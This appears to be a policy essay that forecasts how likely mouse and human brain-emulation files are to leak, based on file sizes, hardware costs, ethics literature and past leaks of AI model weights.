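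Eight bytes per synapse may be too few. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists other details a faithful emulation might have to track, including ion concentrations, receptor density, chemical changes to proteins, and which genes are switched on. The assumption also leaves out the state of each cell, which takes up 1 to 100 kilobytes even for a fairly simple model neuron, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. For a mouse, that comes to between 70 gigabytes and 7 terabytes, though some of it presumably duplicates the synapse data. In the worst case, the mouse file would be about five times as large and take 11 hours to download.

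Eight bytes per synapse may also be too many. A fly's 50 million synapses join only about 15 million pairs of neurons, and a program can store one combined strength for each pair. Linssen and Koene note that some brain models use 8 bits or fewer for each number. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) allows about 1,000 terabytes for the strengths of 10<sup>15</sup> human synapses, or one byte each. That much data would take 53 days to download instead of 420, but it doesn't include the list of which neurons connect to which.

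### Hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fly emulation would run on one modern graphics chip, a mouse emulation on a small cluster of chips, and a human emulation only on a very large cluster. On their website, they estimate that the mouse emulation needs 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the human emulation about 10<sup>19</sup>. The human figure is in the *exascale* range (10<sup>18</sup> and above), which only the world's largest computers reach. A few companies already own clusters that could in theory run at this speed.

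Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20 chips, and a human brain 20,000. In 2023 Presser put the rental price of one high-end chip at about $2 an hour. At that price, a mouse emulation would cost $40 an hour to run, which many hobbyists could afford for an evening, and a human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

The largest attempt so far took place at Fudan University in China in 2024. According to Schons, researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of simulated time. That took about ten hours of computing, which would cost about $280,000 at the same rental price. The result was not an emulation of anybody, because the researchers had guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells and had given each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the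 synapses a real one has.

These requirements will fall, as they already have for flies. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a model of all 166,700 MaleCNS neurons on one low-cost programmable chip. The chip took 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, although it ran slower than real time when Ye stimulated the neurons very heavily. A year earlier, other researchers had needed 12 specialized chips for a somewhat smaller fly model.

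Ye fitted the model onto one chip partly by compressing the state of each neuron from 41 bits to 24. This is early evidence on whether brain models still work after the kind of rounding that let LLaMA run on laptops. Ye showed pictures of handwritten digits to the simulated fly and trained a small program to read the digits from the fly's neural activity. After compression, the program gave the same answer for all 10,000 test pictures. But in a longer run, only 42 per cent of spikes matched the uncompressed model exactly. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed more than 60 per cent of the spikes and changed 987 answers.

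Careful compression can thus preserve what a model does on one test while changing much of its detailed activity. This would not matter to someone who wanted a mouse emulation for a video game, but someone who wanted a particular person, with that person's memories, might get something subtly different and have no way of telling.

A human emulation would take much longer to come within reach. Going from 20,000 chips to 20 requires a thousandfold improvement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes about 13 years if processors are the bottleneck, 29 if memory is, and 41 if the connections are. Schons says that moving data is the main bottleneck today, which favours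 the longer estimates.

Better software could shorten the wait. Most simulations update every synapse at every time step, but an *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when the neuron that feeds it fires. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude, though it would not shrink the file.

Similar abilities may also be achievable with less computing power. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough for brain-like competence. That is a ten-thousandth of the figure for a human emulation, and within reach of a single high-end AI chip. But nobody knows how to convert an emulation into such an efficient program. Competence is also a lower standard than reproducing a particular brain, so a thief who wanted the person and not just the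 skills would still need the large cluster.

### Demand, substitutes and planned releases

Hobbyists built games on a fly connectome in September, which shows that interest in a brain file can surge within days of publicity. A mouse emulation would probably attract at least as much attention. However, people wanted LLaMA because it was useful to them, and a mouse emulation would be mostly a curiosity. Drug companies are an exception, since researchers hope to test psychiatric and neurological treatments on emulations before trying them on animals. But a company could apply for access, and it would risk a lawsuit by using a stolen copy.

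A human emulation would be one of the most famous files in the world. People might want to study it, talk to it, hold it for ransom or put it to work. The last motive is probably weaker than it looked when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008, because AI models can now do a great deal of intellectual work on far fewer than 20,000 chips. The other motives don't depend on how much computing power the emulation needs.

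Free alternatives seem to have protected OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 from leaks, and they might protect a mouse emulation too. Schons believes that a full map of a mouse brain could now be made in about five years for $100 million. At that price several groups could make one, and connectome projects usually publish their maps. If one laboratory restricted its mouse emulation and another gave a similar one away, few people would bother to leak the first. An emulation of a human volunteer who had agreed to publication might satisfy people who were simply curious, but not someone who wanted a particular person's memories or secrets.

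Academic groups often have to publish data eventually, because some funders require it. If the makers of a mouse emulation announced a release date, recipients might think an early leak would do little harm, as the recipients of SDXL 0.9 perhaps did. An owner that isn't sure it will publish should therefore not promise to.

### Copying and theft in the literature on emulation

Philosophers were writing about stolen emulations well before LLaMA leaked, including Anders Sandberg in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2016). In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or alter it, and that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". In a talk covered by Gizmodo, he also raised the possibility of bootleg minds and disputes over who owns a brain scan.

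Undetected copies of a chatbot hardly matter, because most of the harm comes from wide use. But a single copy of a person could be a serious wrong even if nobody else ever heard of it.

Chomanski explains why in terms of vulnerability. A person is extremely vulnerable to someone who alone can supply something the person needs and is free to withhold it. Having several independent suppliers makes the person less vulnerable. Extra copies of an emulation do not make any of them less vulnerable, even if a thousand people hold copies, because each running copy still depends entirely on whoever controls its computer.

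Chomanski thinks that whether it is acceptable to create such a vulnerable being depends on how people can be expected to treat it. It would be acceptable if everyone always acted justly, but wrong in a world of sadists, where no institution could fix the problem. Real people are somewhere in between, so much depends on rules and oversight. Vetting is meant to keep an emulation among people who will follow those rules, and a leak gives it to people whom nobody has chosen or can supervise.

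Recipients who accepted this argument would have a strong reason not to share a human file, but a weaker reason not to share a mouse file. Sandberg considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. Many of the approved laboratories would experiment on living mice, so the analogy would hardly persuade their staff that a simulated mouse was off limits.

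A researcher who believed that an emulation was a person, and that its owner was mistreating it, might also smuggle out a copy to rescue it. The emulated person might even ask them to. Recipients of chatbot weights in 2022 and 2023 had no comparable motive. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* treats responsibility for an emulated mind's wellbeing as a question to settle before the technology matures. Settling it would also help prevent leaks, because researchers who trusted an independent guardian to act on their complaints would have less reason to smuggle out a copy.

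### Forecasts for mouse and human emulations

No laboratory has ever sent out a mouse or human emulation, so any forecast has to borrow its leak rate from AI models. The low estimates below assume that each laboratory behaves like an institution approved for OPT-175B, with a chance of leaking of about 0.1 per cent a year. The high estimates assume that outsiders want the file as much as they wanted LLaMA. In that case one recipient in 1,000 leaks it each week for ten weeks, after which interest fades. (The 1,000 is a guess.)

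| File and recipients | Chance of a public copy in the first year | Best guess | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 20 laboratories | 2–20% | 6% | How much outsiders want the file |
| Mouse, 200 laboratories | 20–85% | 40% | How far laboratories act independently |
| Human, 5 institutions | 1–10% | 3% | Whether thieves can get into the least secure institution |

The best guesses for a mouse emulation take the middle estimate for OPT-175B, a 0.15 per cent chance of a leak per institution over six months, and double it to cover a year. The chance of a leak within a year is then 6 per cent if 20 laboratories have the emulation and 45 per cent if 200 do. The second figure is probably a little too high because laboratories would not act independently, so 40 per cent seems more reasonable.

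The forecast for 20 laboratories is well below the 25% to 50% chance of a leak estimated from OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 for files that few people can run or that have good substitutes, because OPT-175B went to more than 600 institutions and AlphaFold 3 to researchers around the world. The forecast would be too low if each laboratory let dozens of students and technicians copy the file.

An announced release date, or a version that ran well on a gaming computer, would push the estimates for a mouse towards the top of the range. A free mouse emulation from another group would push them towards the bottom. If an owner started with 20 laboratories and added the other 180 gradually over the year, the risk in that year would be roughly halfway between the table's figures for 20 and 200 laboratories.

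For a human emulation, the same calculation with five institutions gives 0.5 to 5 per cent. The table doubles this to 1 to 10 per cent because the calculation mostly reflects leaks by recipients, whereas a human file would also attract professional thieves. The size of the file, the cost of running it and the recipients' consciences would all make a leak less likely. Nobody has data on the relative weight of these factors, so the range is a judgement, and a forecaster who expected governments to try to steal the file could reasonably choose a higher one. However, the table covers only public copies, and a government that stole the file would probably keep its copy secret.

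The leak risks for mouse and human emulations might diverge over five years. At a steady 6 per cent a year, a mouse emulation in 20 laboratories would have a 27 per cent chance of leaking within five years, but by then a free alternative might have removed the reason to leak it. A human emulation at 3 per cent a year would have a 14 per cent chance, and its yearly risk would be more likely to rise as computing got cheaper. A defensible range for the human emulation's five-year risk is 5 to 40 per cent.

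### Whether AI hobbyists are the wrong comparison

Someone could object to basing these forecasts about neuroscientists on the behavior of 4chan users. Leaked chatbots and image generators had an enormous audience of hobbyists, many of whom believed software should be free. Researchers with an emulation file would have to consider their careers, ethics committees and employers.

The objection is partly right about demand. Hobbyists made the AI leaks spread so quickly, and a file that interests only specialists would spread much less. But most of the files probably leaked through approved researchers or an approved customer's staff. The likely recipients of a mouse emulation are much more like these people than like the crowd that downloaded the files.

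That crowd exists in neuroscience too. Software engineers and a graduate student built the best-known fly projects, and most of them would not be among the 500 people whom Zanichelli and colleagues count as working on emulation. They did not need a leak because the fly data were freely available. A restricted mouse emulation would be the first brain file that such people wanted but could not get.

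The comparison with AI has a weakness in that all of the fast leaks happened within 18 months in one excited community. The low estimates therefore rely on OPT-175B, which that community largely ignored. A set of restricted neuroscience files tracked for years would be a better comparison, but no one seems to have compiled one.

### Whether researchers would guard a person more carefully

Most researchers would surely be more reluctant to leak a human emulation than a chatbot, because the emulation may be a copy of a colleague or a patient. This is the main reason the forecast probability of a leak is so low, despite the enormous interest a human emulation would attract.

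A single careless recipient could leak an emulation, even if most recipients are careful. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation could be conscious, and Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the particular chemistry of living neurons. A recipient convinced by this argument would see the file as a very detailed recording and might feel no more guilt about sharing it than about sharing LLaMA. An owner could ask applicants what they believe, but applicants could lie to get the file.

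Concern for real people, who are undoubtedly conscious, has not always restrained those who get hold of leaked files. Users of the leaked Stable Diffusion model reportedly made fake pornography of celebrities. These users were not the approved researchers, but they could get the file only because someone passed it on.

Good intentions also do little to prevent accidents or theft. A researcher who cared deeply about an emulated person could still leave the file on a badly configured server, and thieves could still steal it from a conscientious laboratory, as they stole NovelAI's weights. Care helps only if it leads to better security. It might, since an institution that believed it was looking after a person would find it hard to justify a cheap server. The institution might also refuse to hold the file and use hosted access instead, leaving thieves one fewer place to steal it from.

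### Whether it matters that few people could run the file

For a mouse, this objection is already weak. Renting 20 chips is cheap, and a patient person might not need them. If each neuron fires about once a second, an event-driven program has to read each connection about once per simulated second. A solid-state drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would read the 1.8-terabyte file in six minutes, so a home computer could run the mouse at about 1/360 of natural speed. This estimate is optimistic and assumes the simplest kind of neuron. Still, chemicalmind was content to run a fly at less than a hundredth of its natural speed.

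The objection is much stronger for a human emulation. Hardly anyone can pay $40,000 an hour, and people who can't run a file have less reason to leak or download it. This is probably part of why OPT-175B stayed private for so long. The same drive would need at least 44 hours for each simulated second of a human brain, so home computers are too slow for now.

However, serious harm requires only one capable holder. If a human emulation existed today, a government or a large company could run a stolen copy, interrogate it, alter it or make more copies. A criminal group might not even have to pay for the computing. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that much of the danger from emulations depends on whether people can protect their computers' processing time from theft. Emulation is comparatively safe if they can, but if processing time is easy to steal, a thief who has the file can also steal the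 means to run it.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that it would be safer for emulation to arrive early, while processors are slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. A leak would partly undo this advantage, because somebody could copy a human emulation when only a few organizations in the world were able to run it, store it, and run it 30 years later on equipment that a small business could afford. An owner choosing which researchers should receive a human emulation would therefore have to consider who could run the file several decades later, when most of those researchers had changed jobs or retired.
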